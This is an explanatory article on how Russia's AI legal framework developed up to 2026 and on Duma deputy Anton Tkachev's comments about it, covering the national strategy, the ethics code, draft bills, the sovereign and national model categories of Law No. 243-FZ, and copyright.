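# Anton Tkachev's views on a comprehensive legal framework for artificial intelligence in Russia

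## Who is Anton Tkachev, and what rules did Russia have for AI before 2026?

Anton Tkachev is a Russian politician from the party New People. He sits in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, where he works on information technology. He has spoken several times about whether Russia needs a separate law on artificial intelligence, mostly in short comments to the press. Over the same period, Russia moved from a voluntary ethics code and scattered provisions to its first law on AI, which Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported in July 2026.

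### Tkachev's posts

In the Duma elected in 2021, Tkachev was first deputy chair of the committee on information policy, information technologies and communications. In the election of 18–20 September 2026, he headed the New People party's list for the Belgorod, Voronezh and Kursk regions but did not win a seat. Ilya Gorbashev, a deputy from the party's federal list, then resigned. The party's central committee gave the seat to Tkachev and said he would keep working on IT, the digital economy and new technologies, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Новые люди» передадут вакантный мандат в Госдуме бывшему депутату Ткачеву* (2026). Two other parties had already replaced deputies in the same way that autumn. The Central Election Commission registered Tkachev on 3 November (Парламентская газета's *ЦИК передал вакантный мандат депутата Госдумы Антону Ткачеву* (2026)).

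Two weeks later, on 17 November, the Duma added him to its committee on digital development and artificial intelligence. The Duma had created the committee on 30 September to handle AI regulation, digital platforms, online marketplaces and unmanned systems, with Alexander Sidyakin of the party United Russia as chair (Кашеварова, 2026, *В Госдуме IX созыва создали комитет по ИИ и цифровому развитию*). Tkachev's old committee keeps telecoms, the media and personal data, though its chair, Sergei Boyarsky, told Кондратьева that he expects some overlap (Кондратьева, 2026, *В Госдуме сообщили о разделе сфер работы информационного и цифрового комитетов*). Tkachev is now on the committee responsible for AI bills, but he is one of its nine members, whereas he ranked second on the old committee. Another member, Anton Nemkin, also comments on AI, and readers of Russian news can easily mistake him or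 a third deputy, Anton Gorelkin, for Tkachev. *Депутат Ткачев вошел в состав Комитета Госдумы по цифровому развитию* (Парламентская газета, 2026) lists all the members.

A Duma deputy can file bills, propose amendments to other people's bills, vote, and speak for their party if it wants them to. The New People party prepared an amendment to the AI bill in July 2026. The party's chair, Alexei Nechaev, wanted AI developers to pay authors for the works they use, Рассейкина (2026) reported in *Нечаев указал на уязвимость авторских прав при использовании ИИ* on the day the Duma passed the bill.

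The government wrote the main bill, and a deputy in Tkachev's position cannot decide what it looks like. In February 2026 the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko described a government draft already in progress, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). Tkachev's remarks about such drafts are therefore a legislator's reactions to a text that others control. They bind nobody and are not evidence of what the government or the committee thinks.

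### Framework laws, by-laws and risk

The government called its project a framework law, meaning a short law that sets definitions and principles and leaves the detail to later acts. Much of that detail is then set out in by-laws, which are binding acts that the government or a ministry issues under a law without a vote in parliament.

Russia's 2020 law on experimental legal regimes (No. 258-FZ) sets general rules and leaves the details to the government. It permits "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test a technology under relaxed rules, but it does not itself authorise any driverless car. The government did that in March 2022 with Resolution No. 309, which allows a Yandex company to run cars with a test driver at set locations in Moscow, in the technology town of Innopolis and in the Sirius territory. The company may also run cars with nobody inside, under a remote operator's control,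 in Innopolis and at the Skolkovo innovation centre. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) describe these rules in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* and count 16 sandboxes, most of them in transport and health. Deputies voted on the sandbox law but not on where Yandex's cars may drive, and the same division of labour would apply to any framework law on AI.

A framework law may or may not include risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter rules for riskier ones. A program that helps a doctor read a scan would need testing and approval before use, while one that suggests films would face few duties or none. Russian health law already comes close to this for medicine. Software can count as a medical product, and its maker must then register it with the health regulator. The regulator has up to 50 business days to decide, not including clinical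 trials. Business Magazine reported that Grigorenko's office had something similar in mind for the whole country, with limits in healthcare, education, the courts and public safety, and no new requirements for the commercial sector for the time being.

### The National AI Strategy

For most of the period before 2026, Russia's most important state document on AI was the National AI Strategy, a presidential policy document rather than a law, which covers AI development up to 2030. Vladimir Putin approved it by Decree No. 490 in October 2019 and revised it heavily by Decree No. 124 on 15 February 2024. TASS reported that the changes ran to around 40 pages and included a new passage on the "unilateral restrictive measures" of "unfriendly countries", the official Russian term for sanctions. According to DataGuidance's *Russia*, the revision also added definitions missing from the 2019 text, including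 those of "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence".

The revised strategy devotes far more space to regulation. The 2019 version named 9 areas in which Russia needed rules, and the 2024 version names 28, by the count of Neznamov and colleagues. The 2024 version also sets the goal of a comprehensive system of legal regulation for developing AI and using it safely. Most of the listed aims would make AI development easier rather than impose strict, all-embracing controls. Officials are to give developers access to more data, including anonymised health data, remove unjustified limits on large generative models, and settle where a developer's responsibility ends. A "comprehensive system" can also consist of many acts, such as sandbox rules, health rules and technical standards, without a single overarching law, so the strategy can be quoted in support of either a general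 AI law or sector-by-sector regulation.

The strategy does have a protective side. In the text reproduced by CNews (2025), it defines "trusted" AI technologies as those that meet safety standards, are built on principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and can be used without any possibility of harm to people or damage to the interests of society and the state. Read literally, this standard would exclude almost all technologies, since nobody can rule out harm. The definition includes no test for deciding whether a system qualifies.

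The president's 2019 decree on AI binds ministers but not companies, because its orders are addressed to the government. CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), shows that the government must report to the president every year and find money for the strategy in the budget. The Russian original, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), is based on the law on strategic planning (No. 172-FZ), which governs how state bodies plan.

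The strategy can still affect companies. Its 2024 revision makes adopting AI a condition for receiving certain subsidies. Parliament can also turn the strategy's aims into legal duties, as it did with access to data. A law of August 2024 (No. 233-FZ) allows the Ministry of Digital Development to require organisations that hold personal data to anonymise it and upload it to a state system. The president had been asking for something similar since 2020, but the obligation came only with the law.

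On 26 November 2026, Putin proposed updating the strategy again, with a horizon of 2036, and adding a national action plan, according to Парламентская газета's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ* (2026).

### The AI Ethics Code

Companies had their own AI Ethics Code, developed by the Alliance for AI, an association of large Russian firms, with support from the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center. The Alliance for AI reported that Yandex, MTS, VK, Sber, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund were among the first to sign it, on 26 October 2021, at a forum attended by a deputy prime minister and a senior Kremlin official. Universities, regional organisations and foreign companies have since joined. The Alliance for AI's official site for the Code, *AI Ethics Code*, showed 1,294 signatories in April 2026.

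*Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* covers only civilian AI, and only matters that Russian law and technical regulation do not yet govern, so each new AI law narrows its scope. Its central principle is that human beings, with their rights and freedoms, are the highest value. Signatories must take steps to ensure that their algorithms and data do not deliberately discriminate, with a generous exception for openly declared rules that treat groups of users differently. They must not allow the use of AI to harm people's life, health or property. They should take care in proportion to the risk a system creates, so the Code already included the risk-based idea in 2021, as an ethical principle.

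Officials like to quote the Code's commitment on responsibility. Signatories may not hand moral choices over to a machine, and a human being or a legal entity must always answer for the consequences of what an AI system does. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko cited this rule in a lecture in September 2026, according to RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The rule doesn't specify which human or which company is responsible, a question that would matter to a court. The Code only recommends that signatories take measures to work that out among themselves.

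Other points are even less strict. For example, the Code only recommends telling users that they are dealing with an AI, and only when human rights or critical areas of life are at stake. The commission that oversees the Code adds on the official site that such disclosure should not be a universal requirement.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and it contains no fines or other penalties for signatories who break it. Each signatory names an ethics officer, preferably within two months of joining. The commission keeps a public register and has a working group that assesses compliance. Membership carries a mild incentive, because state bodies and business partners may take it into account when they give out support. The Code gives people harmed by a signatory's AI system nothing that would help them in court, so they have to rely on ordinary law. Tkachev has nonetheless treated ethics as sufficient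 in at least one area, companies' own use of AI, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *В Госдуме считают лишним регулирование применения ИИ в корпоративных делах*.

### The statute book in April 2024

Ordinary law rarely mentioned AI by name. On 11 April 2024 Alexander Khinshtein, who then chaired the information policy committee and was Tkachev's superior there, told journalists that AI appeared in only two Russian laws, and in both only "in the form of referencing norms", meaning provisions that mention a subject without really regulating it. He welcomed the ethical declarations that business had accepted, but thought AI needed a separate law that would set boundaries without holding back technical progress, as Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) reported.

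Interfax did not report which two laws Khinshtein meant. The most likely candidates are the sandbox law and a law of April 2020 (No. 123-FZ) that set up an AI experiment in Moscow. If so, he understated the second, which has artificial intelligence in its title and gives participating developers access to anonymised data. Counting only laws that name AI also leaves out laws that regulate it under other terms. Since 2023, websites that use recommendation algorithms have had to inform their users and publish how the algorithms work. The medical software rules are older.

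The clearest gap was liability. Putin had instructed the government in 2021 and again in 2023 to settle who is responsible for harm that AI causes. Parliament responded in July 2024 with rules that cover only the sandboxes. Participants must insure themselves against claims for harm to life, health or property, and a commission investigates each case to identify who was responsible.

Neznamov and colleagues agree that Russia had no general AI law, but they call the existing framework "fairly well-developed" and would rather close such gaps with a mixture of sectoral laws, ethics and technical standards. They also cite surveys in which the share of developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. All three authors work for Sberbank, one of the country's main AI developers, and Neznamov chairs the Ethics Code's commission, which is reason for some caution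 about their assessment. The surveys show that developers could tolerate the existing rules, but they don't measure whether people affected by AI decisions had enough protection.

Earlier proposals for a general law had not been enacted. The internet entrepreneur Dmitry Grishin proposed a law on robots in 2016, and a research centre followed with a model convention on AI and robotics in 2017, both mainly to start a discussion. Khinshtein wanted to cover AI in the Digital Code, a codification of internet and technology law that he and the Ministry of Digital Development were preparing. When he spoke, nobody had started drafting the AI provisions. Public discussion of a draft law on AI systems began ten months later, in February 2025.

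## What risk-based rules were proposed, and what did Tkachev say about them?

Two drafts proposed general rules for AI in Russia before the summer of 2026. One circulated in the Duma in spring 2025, and the Ministry of Digital Development published the other in March 2026. Tkachev made no known public comment on either. In those years, he and his party's leader, Alexei Nechaev, put forward two narrower proposals about what people may know or refuse when an organisation uses AI on them.

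### The amendment of November 2024

Russian companies often include a customer's consent to the processing of personal data in a long user agreement. A bill that reached the Duma in July 2024 would require them to ask for it separately, and deputies passed it in first reading on 29 October. Nechaev and Tkachev then prepared an amendment for the second reading that would also require the consent form to state that AI will process the data, according to *AI in law* on the news site www1.ru. The law already required such forms to list what the company will do with the data and by what methods, so the amendment would add one item to that list.

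The amendment would probably have had a modest effect. Consent is only one of the legal grounds on which a Russian company can process personal data, and a company relying on another ground would not have had to mention AI. As www1.ru describes it, the amendment also did not let a customer agree to the processing but refuse the use of AI. Its outcome is unclear, as there is no known report of a vote on it.

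### The 2025 draft

In February 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko ruled out AI legislation for the next two years. The government believed that early restrictions could slow the technology down and that Russia should first watch what other countries did (www1.ru, *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года*, 2025).

The Duma was nevertheless soon discussing a strict draft law, "On Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Russia". www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?*, which draws on the business outlet RBC, lists its main elements. The draft sorted AI systems by level of risk and banned those with an "unacceptable level of risk", a phrase familiar from the European Union's AI Act. It also required state certification and labelling of AI systems, made developers liable for harm to life, health or property, and dealt with copyright.

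www1.ru gives neither the names of the other risk levels nor a definition of unacceptable risk, so it is impossible to tell from its account which systems the draft would have banned. It is also unclear whether every system needed a state certificate or only the riskier ones. If all of them did, the draft would have been risk-based mostly in name.

It is just as unclear who wrote the draft. www1.ru names no author and says only that the draft was meant to implement the National AI Strategy. It was probably not a government bill, given what Grigorenko had just said. The legal scholar Paschenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Bill*, also describes the ministry's text of March 2026 as the first officially published AI bill from a federal executive body. The 2025 draft has no known bill number or filing date. In December 2025 the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said there was still no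 basic law governing relations between AI and humans, according to Interfax's *State Duma speaker proposes studying China's AI regulation practices* (2025).

The deputy www1.ru quotes on the draft is Andrey Svintsov, then a deputy chair of the information policy committee. He wanted to start with mandatory labelling and called control over AI content inevitable. Tkachev was first deputy chair of the same committee, but Svintsov's comments don't show that Tkachev agreed.

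### The letter of May 2025

Tkachev made his second proposal at about this time, when he and Nechaev wrote to Grigorenko asking that the rules then in preparation let people receive medical and educational services without AI. They argued that people should have a choice because a mistake in health or education can have serious consequences. www1.ru's *38% of Russians Distrust AI in Hospitals* (2025) reported the letter on 2 May, citing TASS. The article supports their argument with a poll by the state-owned pollster VTsIOM, in which 38% of Russians did not trust AI technologies and 52% were willing to use them. The 38% figure is about AI in general, although the headline applies it to hospitals.

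This is the closest Tkachev came in the period to risk-based regulation, since the letter singles out two fields where errors can do serious harm. But a right to refuse, unlike a risk level, puts no duties on the maker of the AI system. It protects only patients who know the hospital is using AI and can find a doctor willing to work without it. The letter was also written on the assumption that some rules were coming. It is not evidence that Tkachev wanted a dedicated AI law or supported the bans and certificates in the 2025 draft.

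### The ministry's draft

The ministry published its bill on 18 March 2026, took comments until 15 April and planned for the law to take effect on 1 September 2027. The bill excluded defence, state security, law enforcement and emergency prevention. KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), a summary by a Moscow law firm, lists seven principles, including a risk-based approach, human rights, technological independence and respect for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

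The draft centred on dividing responsibilities among four roles. The table combines definitions from Soloviova's *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (2026) with duties from *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a guide by another law firm, BGP Litigation.

| Role | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever designs, trains, tests or modifies a model | Keep out features that could lead to discrimination; document how the model works and its limits; model the likely risks; tell the operator which uses the law prohibits |
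| Operator | Whoever runs an AI system | Write a safe-use manual; test for illegal uses; log incidents; name the staff responsible for safety; suspend the system at once if it threatens life, health, property, state security or the environment |
| Service owner | Whoever holds the rights to the service that gives people access to AI | Set rules of access; tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; restrict illegal content; label synthetic material |
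| User | Whoever uses the service | Follow the access rules; stay within the law; leave the safety mechanisms alone |

The draft also sorted models into three categories, but by origin and trustworthiness rather than potential harm. The criteria for "sovereign" and "national" models were identical. Russian citizens and companies had to carry out every stage of development and training in Russia, using datasets that Russians had compiled there. A "trusted" model had to meet the security requirements of the FSB and of FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control, process data only in Russia and satisfy quality standards for its industry. State information systems and important state-owned facilities in the critical information infrastructure (the computer systems on which essential services depend) could use only trusted models.

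Paschenko found no classification of risks in the text, no risk levels and no consequences attached to them. One article required regulators to consider the likelihood and scale of harm when they wrote rules, and others mentioned risk in passing. The bill left the criteria, conformity checks and security requirements to by-laws. Paschenko concludes that each authority would have decided for itself what "risk-based" meant, which undercuts one of the bill's basic principles. BGP Litigation calls the approach the most balanced one for a fast-changing technology, though it too expects a period of uncertainty while officials write the missing rules. Paschenko's argument is stronger, at least on the text as published, because a company could learn its role from the text but not its risk level. In this respect the ministry's draft was less risk-based than the 2025 draft.

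### A bank's chatbot under the ministry's draft

KKMP considers cases like a bank offering its customers a chatbot that gets its answers from another firm's model through an API, a connection that lets one program call on another. The bank is an operator because it uses an outside model and a service owner because it opens the service to outside users, so it has to carry out both sets of duties. If it took an open model and trained it further on its own data, changing the model's weights (its internal numerical settings), it could also count as a developer.

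Before launch, the bank must test whether customers could use the chatbot for something illegal, write a manual and appoint someone responsible for safety. It must tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If more than 500,000 people in Russia use the chatbot each day, the bank must also notify Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, keep user information in Russia for three years and messages for six months, and give data to the authorities when the law requires it. This threshold depends on audience size, so it would cover a popular chatbot even if it were harmless and miss a dangerous one with few users.

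Under the ministry's draft, a bank whose chatbot turned down a loan with no human involved would have to tell the customer that the decision was automatic. The customer could then demand an explanation and a review involving a person, according to BGP Litigation. A separate right to receive the service without AI would apply only in cases that the government lists. According to KKMP, a pre-court complaint procedure would cover state bodies and organisations with state participation, which would include a state bank but apparently not a private one. Existing law is stricter in one respect. BGP Litigation points out that the law on personal data forbids decisions with legal consequences based solely on automated processing, unless the person has agreed in writing. The draft allowed such decisions with notice and a chance to challenge the result, and it set no standard for how explainable they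 had to be.

Finally, if the chatbot gives advice that breaks the law and costs a customer money, the bank is liable when it knew or should have known that this could happen, unless it proves that it took "exhaustive measures" to prevent the result and complied with the law. That standard is hard to meet with a language model, because its owner can't list in advance everything it might say. If the bank pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer, but it must prove that the harm came only from defects that existed at handover and that it could not have found with due care. With an API there is hardly a handover, since the developer keeps the model and can change it at any time. BGP Litigation notes that Russia has no case law on such disputes and that courts would need specialised experts to find where in the chain the fault arose.

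A private bank would not have needed a trusted model at first, but the government could have extended that requirement to other critical infrastructure. The Bank of Russia was among the bodies that would set the quality standards.

### The objections and the retreat

More than 150 experts commented during the consultation, including representatives of the oil company Rosneft, the mobile operator MegaFon and the main business associations. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs*, citing RBC's reading of the reviews, reports that the rules on sovereign and national models drew the most criticism. Rosneft called them technically unworkable because open sources contained too little Russian-language data and the computing infrastructure did not yet exist. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the Association of European Businesses and the Association of Digital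 Platforms said that no model then operating in Russia met all the criteria, since every Russian developer relies on foreign components and open datasets. APKIT, an association of IT companies, asked how "sovereign" differed from "national".

These groups had an obvious interest in lighter rules, so their warnings about higher costs and slower launches are unsurprising. The point about foreign components is more serious, because the ministry could check it and several organisations made it. The European association argued that officials can't use concepts such as "high moral ideals" to decide whether a model may enter the market, because they are not legal categories. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* went further, arguing that the bill was really about controlling what users ask and what machines answer. The duty to restrict illegal content and the data-retention rules are some evidence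 for this, though much of the bill dealt with other things.

According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, a body of lawyers that advises the president on civil law, also objected that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The bill would have protected original creations whether a human or an automated system made them, whereas the Civil Code ties authorship to a person's creative work.

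The government made concessions in stages. By late May it had dropped the limits on training data but kept all three categories of model, as National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The June version covered only large foundation models rather than AI in general, and it dropped the trusted category, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). ComNews's *Правительство представило новую версию закона об ИИ* (2026) adds that the government also removed a clause on cross-border AI, which had raised fears of a ban on foreign chatbots. The provisions on liability and on copyright in AI-made works were also removed. Denuo attributes these changes to the presidential council. That seems plausible for copyright, but companies had criticized the trusted models before the government dropped them, so the council is unlikely to be the only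 cause.

### Tkachev's part in the debate

Tkachev is not known to have taken part publicly in this dispute. He is also not known to have commented from 2024 to the spring of 2026 on whether Russia needed a dedicated AI law, or on risk levels, the National AI Strategy or the AI Ethics Code. Khinshtein made the April 2024 call for a separate law. In July 2026, Tkachev said ethical limits are enough for companies' internal use of AI, but Агентство «Москва» does not quote him as mentioning the Code.

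The ministry's draft had a provision similar to the proposal in his letter to Grigorenko. On 10 March, www1.ru's *The Right to Human Contact* (2026) described a plan to make companies transfer customers to a human operator on request. This was broader than the letter, which covered only medicine and education. The text published eight days later limited the right to cases the government would choose, so patients and students would have no right to refuse AI until a by-law named them. Nothing on record shows that the ministry took the idea from Tkachev and Nechaev. Denuo's account of the bill the Duma passed in July mentions no right to service without AI.

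## What does the 2026 AI law do, and why does Tkachev call it balanced?

In June 2026 the government turned the ministry's draft into a bill on supporting Russian AI, and the Duma passed it less than two weeks after receiving it. On 11 July, three days after the vote, Tkachev explained that he thought the law balanced access to foreign technology with control of Russian data. The law's critics, however, were mostly worried about what AI systems can do to the people who use them.

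### From strict rules to incentives

On 22 June RT described the rewritten bill as a move from strictly regulating the industry to encouraging it. The government filed it on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Deputies passed it in first reading on 7 July and in third reading on 8 July, which left about a day for amendments. Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported that the Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 17 July. The president signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

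The bill went from filing to adoption in 13 days. In Российская газета's *Закон для нейросети* (2026), Valentin Malykh, who runs language-model development at a subsidiary of the mobile operator MTS, put the average in the previous Duma at about half a year. The version deputies voted on no longer contained much of the text the public had commented on in spring.

The law has no equivalent of the risk levels, bans and state certificates in the 2025 draft. The government also removed the trusted models, the liability rules and most of the duties that the ministry's draft had placed on operators and service owners.

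### What the 13 articles contain

The law defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, match or exceed the results of human intellectual work. This definition is broad, but almost nothing in the law applies to AI in general. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, point out that the main obligations apply only to large foundation models. To qualify, a model must have at least 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks, and perform intellectual tasks about as well as a human or better. Their examples are YandexGPT, Sber's GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

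One billion parameters is a low threshold, since the large models businesses use today start at around 3 billion, according to Denuo. The requirement that a model be general-purpose probably excludes more systems than the size threshold does. Recommendation engines, computer vision and other specialised tools fall outside the law.

Within this group, a model can obtain the status of a sovereign or a national model. Either status makes the developer eligible for easier access to data and for state support, which may include money, property, guarantees and information. In return, the developer must take measures to secure the model, set rules for operating it and keep technical documentation that lets others judge whether it is safe to use. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), these duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models, not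 to developers of other large models. The law also covers copyright and the labelling of AI-made content.

### What the law leaves to by-laws

Much of the law's substance is still missing, because the government has yet to decide how a model obtains its status, who checks it, what support the developer gets and where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. The law makes violators liable, but there are no specific penalties yet, as sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes.

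The definitions and general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026 (ПРАЙМ's *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* (2026)). The rules on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027. If the government then reserves a field for these models, organisations already using another large model there on that date may keep it until 1 September 2032, provided it processes and stores data in Russia.

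Work on the by-laws began before the law passed. A draft government resolution from early July would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main AI regulator and give it 20 new functions, according to SecurityLab's *Минцифры готовят роль главного регулятора ИИ в России* (2026). In August, officials and technology companies discussed what should happen when a developer updates a model. One option was to attach the status to a particular version and let later versions in the same line go through a simpler check, Российская газета reported.

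On 27 November the ministry published a package of draft by-laws for public discussion. Under the drafts, the developer of a national model must independently control the model's essential characteristics and be free to train it further, even if that changes what it does. Developers of both kinds of model would get access to state data, except personal data and legally protected secrets, and could request datasets that the state catalogues do not yet contain, according to ПРАЙМ. Because the by-laws are still drafts, it is not yet clear exactly which models will qualify. In August, CNews concluded that far from all AI companies would qualify.

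### Tkachev's account of the two categories

Tkachev told Вести, the news service of Russian state television, that many people confuse sovereign and national AI models (*Депутат: закон об ИИ в России позволяет сохранять баланс в развитии технологий*, 2026). He said a sovereign model comes from Russia and consists entirely of Russian components, while a national model draws on the experience of other countries that have done well in some part of AI. He called this "a good balancing position" because Russia can use the best foreign technology and still keep its own data storage secure. He added that a national model must run on Russia's own servers when it processes Russian data.

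The table sets his description beside the requirements that Pepeliaev Group and Denuo list.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model | Tkachev on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under Russian control | The same | Not mentioned |
| Development | The developer carries out every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | The developer sets and changes the essential characteristics, which the government will list | Sovereign: made in Russia |
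| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source licence | Sovereign: none. National: draws on other countries' experience |
| Servers | Data centres in Russia that belong to Russian entities | The same | Mentioned for national models only |
| Content | A check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same | Not mentioned |

His description of the sovereign model is roughly right, though "components" is ambiguous. Pepeliaev Group lists no requirement for Russian chips. Both kinds of model may be trained on foreign data, according to Черновол (2026) in *Новые законы в России*, a monitor by the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow. "Russian control" means that a Russian side must hold more than 50% of the votes in the company, so a joint venture with a foreign minority partner could own a sovereign model.

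Tkachev's account of the server requirement is incomplete. Both categories must use local servers, but a listener could easily conclude from his account that the rule applies only to developers who use foreign technology. Grigorenko's office had said that the requirement was the same for both categories when the government filed the bill. Developers don't have to own the servers and can use space in a data centre owned by another Russian company.

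### Does the law strike that balance?

Tkachev has a point about the categories. Unlike the ministry's draft, the law gives them different criteria and lets a company build a national model on an open foreign one such as Qwen or DeepSeek. Many Russian businesses already build on such models, so the change answers the business associations' objection about foreign components.

But "the best" foreign technology is an overstatement, because a national model can use only what foreign developers release under an open licence, which rules out the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The law doesn't prohibit foreign models, so it doesn't stop Russians from using these services directly, and they don't need the national category to do so. The category adds state support for models with foreign parts, and possibly access to markets that the government closes to others.

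The data half of the argument is weaker. The server requirement applies only to models with sovereign or national status, which developers don't have to seek. The ministry's draft had extended storage duties to any AI service with a large audience, but the final law narrowed them to these models, as Chernovol notes. Other services still have to follow the law on personal data, which requires companies to collect Russian citizens' data in databases located in Russia, whoever owns the data centre. Local servers mainly keep data away from foreign companies and governments, and do little against leaks or misuse inside Russia.

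Tkachev was more tentative about financial support. He expected the government to put together at least the relief that IT companies already get on VAT, profit tax and social contributions, but said it remained to be seen how targeted this would be. The law promises no particular tax break, and ПРАЙМ's account of the November package doesn't mention one. A developer that already receives the IT relief would gain little if the government only offered it again under another name.

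### "No restrictions or bans"

Days before Tkachev's comment, Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko made the bolder claim that the law served only to develop technology and contained no restrictions or bans. In September he repeated that it "does not introduce any bans" and added that the state could hardly support AI before the law had defined it, Вести reported.

The claim is defensible if it refers to what the law prohibits directly, because the law itself contains no ban. Applying for a status is voluntary, so the requirements on servers and ownership are conditions for a benefit. But the government can reserve a field for sovereign and national models without another vote in the Duma, which would make the status compulsory there in practice. Everyone working in that field would then have to stop using other large models by 2032 at the latest. Grigorenko's office said in June that it planned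 to use sovereign and national models first at important critical infrastructure facilities (Российская газета). Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect the restrictions to start with state information systems, but warn that the list could grow.

If the government reserves only a few sensitive systems, companies elsewhere can still choose between Russian and foreign models, and Tkachev's description of the law as balanced is reasonably accurate. If it reserves whole industries, those industries won't be able to use much of the foreign technology he wants Russia to use.

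### The critics and the industry's reply

Two days before the first reading, BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026) reported that Natalya Kasperskaya, a co-founder of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, had criticized the revised bill. The critics said the bill did not protect citizens' rights, left key terms undefined and could lock in the advantage of the largest companies.

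The first complaint is the strongest. Chernovol gives the example of a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers and a factory that uses it to spot defective goods. Both systems are too small and specialised for the law to cover, yet errors at the bank can cost people money and errors at the factory can put unsafe products on sale. The European Union's AI Act instead sets duties according to risk. Even when a bank's chatbot runs on a large model, the Russian law gives the bank no safety duties as the provider of the service. Ordinary law still gives citizens some protection, including the limits on automated decisions in the law on personal data, but the AI law adds very little.

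The complaint about undefined terms is partly right. The law defines AI and large foundation models, but it doesn't set out how to measure a model's conformity with traditional values, which every model must demonstrate to obtain either status. Developers therefore can't know in advance whether their models will pass, and Chernovol warns that officials will have wide discretion, which invites corruption. At the August talks, participants agreed to consider letting several vetted organisations carry out the assessment, which would divide the power among them but still leave the assessment without a standard.

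The largest companies can most easily afford Russian data centres and the work of qualifying, and they would then get state support and perhaps reserved markets. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), an analysis by a Russian law firm, describes these advantages as a legal risk for the companies themselves. The competition authority could find that they dominate the market, and they would then have to avoid abuses such as refusing rivals access to big data without good reason. Competition law could therefore limit the damage, but only after a company had become dominant.

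BFM.ru reported that part of the industry nevertheless preferred the new version to the old one, while admitting that some provisions were questionable. Chulpan Gossamova, who heads the industry body Digital Economy, argued that focusing on large models would spare small products excessive regulation. Small developers do avoid the paperwork, but they also miss out on the support, which goes only to sovereign and national models. Her argument therefore addresses concerns about costs better than those about competition.

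### What Tkachev means by safety

In his July comment, Tkachev used the Russian word *безопасность*, which covers both safety and security, to refer to data storage. His other concern was where the technology comes from. He did not address harm that the models might cause, such as a wrong diagnosis, an unfair refusal of credit or a convincing fake. He also didn't mention the developers' security and documentation duties, which would have supported his case.

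Tkachev knew about such harm, which was the reason for his letter to Grigorenko in May 2025. The letter's proposal reappeared in October 2026 in an expert draft law on the safe use of AI systems. Российская газета reported that the draft would let people refuse to deal with AI in certain cases and require a human to review significant decisions. The draft has no official status, and Grigorenko said in September that the government was not planning a second package of AI measures for now.

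## Where does Tkachev want rules to wait, and where does he want them stricter?

In the weeks after the Duma passed the 2026 AI law, Tkachev advised waiting to set firm rules on copyright and on labelling AI-made content, mainly because he expected foreign developers to ignore rules that Russian developers would have to obey. He also saw no need for a law on how companies use AI internally, but he wanted harsher sentences for offenders who use AI.

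### Copyright

Under the law, using AI to extract information from copyrighted works, compare or classify them, or find patterns in them does not infringe copyright. Developers may also train models on such works if they obtained access lawfully and no technical restriction blocks analysis, according to Агентство «Москва». An author who sets no restriction in effect agrees to unpaid training. One such restriction is a meta-tag, a line in a web page's code that specifies what automated programs may do. A rights holder can bring a claim against a developer who ignores it, Grigorenko's office told Российская газета the day before the final vote.

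Press accounts differ on the scope of the exception. The newspaper Аргументы и факты says it covers sovereign and national models, whereas Агентство «Москва» mentions developers in general.

On 11 July Tkachev told Вести that copyright was a matter for the Civil Code and that the AI law needed very fine tuning on this point. He said firm rules could be a "trap" because Russian developers would follow them while developers in the West or Asia might not care. Russia could then become a "donor" of valuable information. He expected more work on the copyright question and did not want it to hold up the technology.

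Suppose a Russian publisher has put forty years of a science magazine online, free to read, and a Russian and a foreign company both want to train a model on it. If Russian law required a licence, the Russian company would have to pay or do without the archive. The foreign company could copy it to servers abroad, and the publisher would have to discover the copying and sue in a foreign court, which is slow and expensive. Tkachev's trap is real in this case, because the Russian company would end up with higher costs or less Russian-language data, which is already scarce.

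Under the 2026 law, the Russian company can train on the publisher's archive for free. The foreign company still copies the archive without paying. The looser rules have removed the Russian company's disadvantage, but they haven't prevented the loss that Tkachev fears. If the exception covers all developers, Russian law also permits the foreign company's copying.

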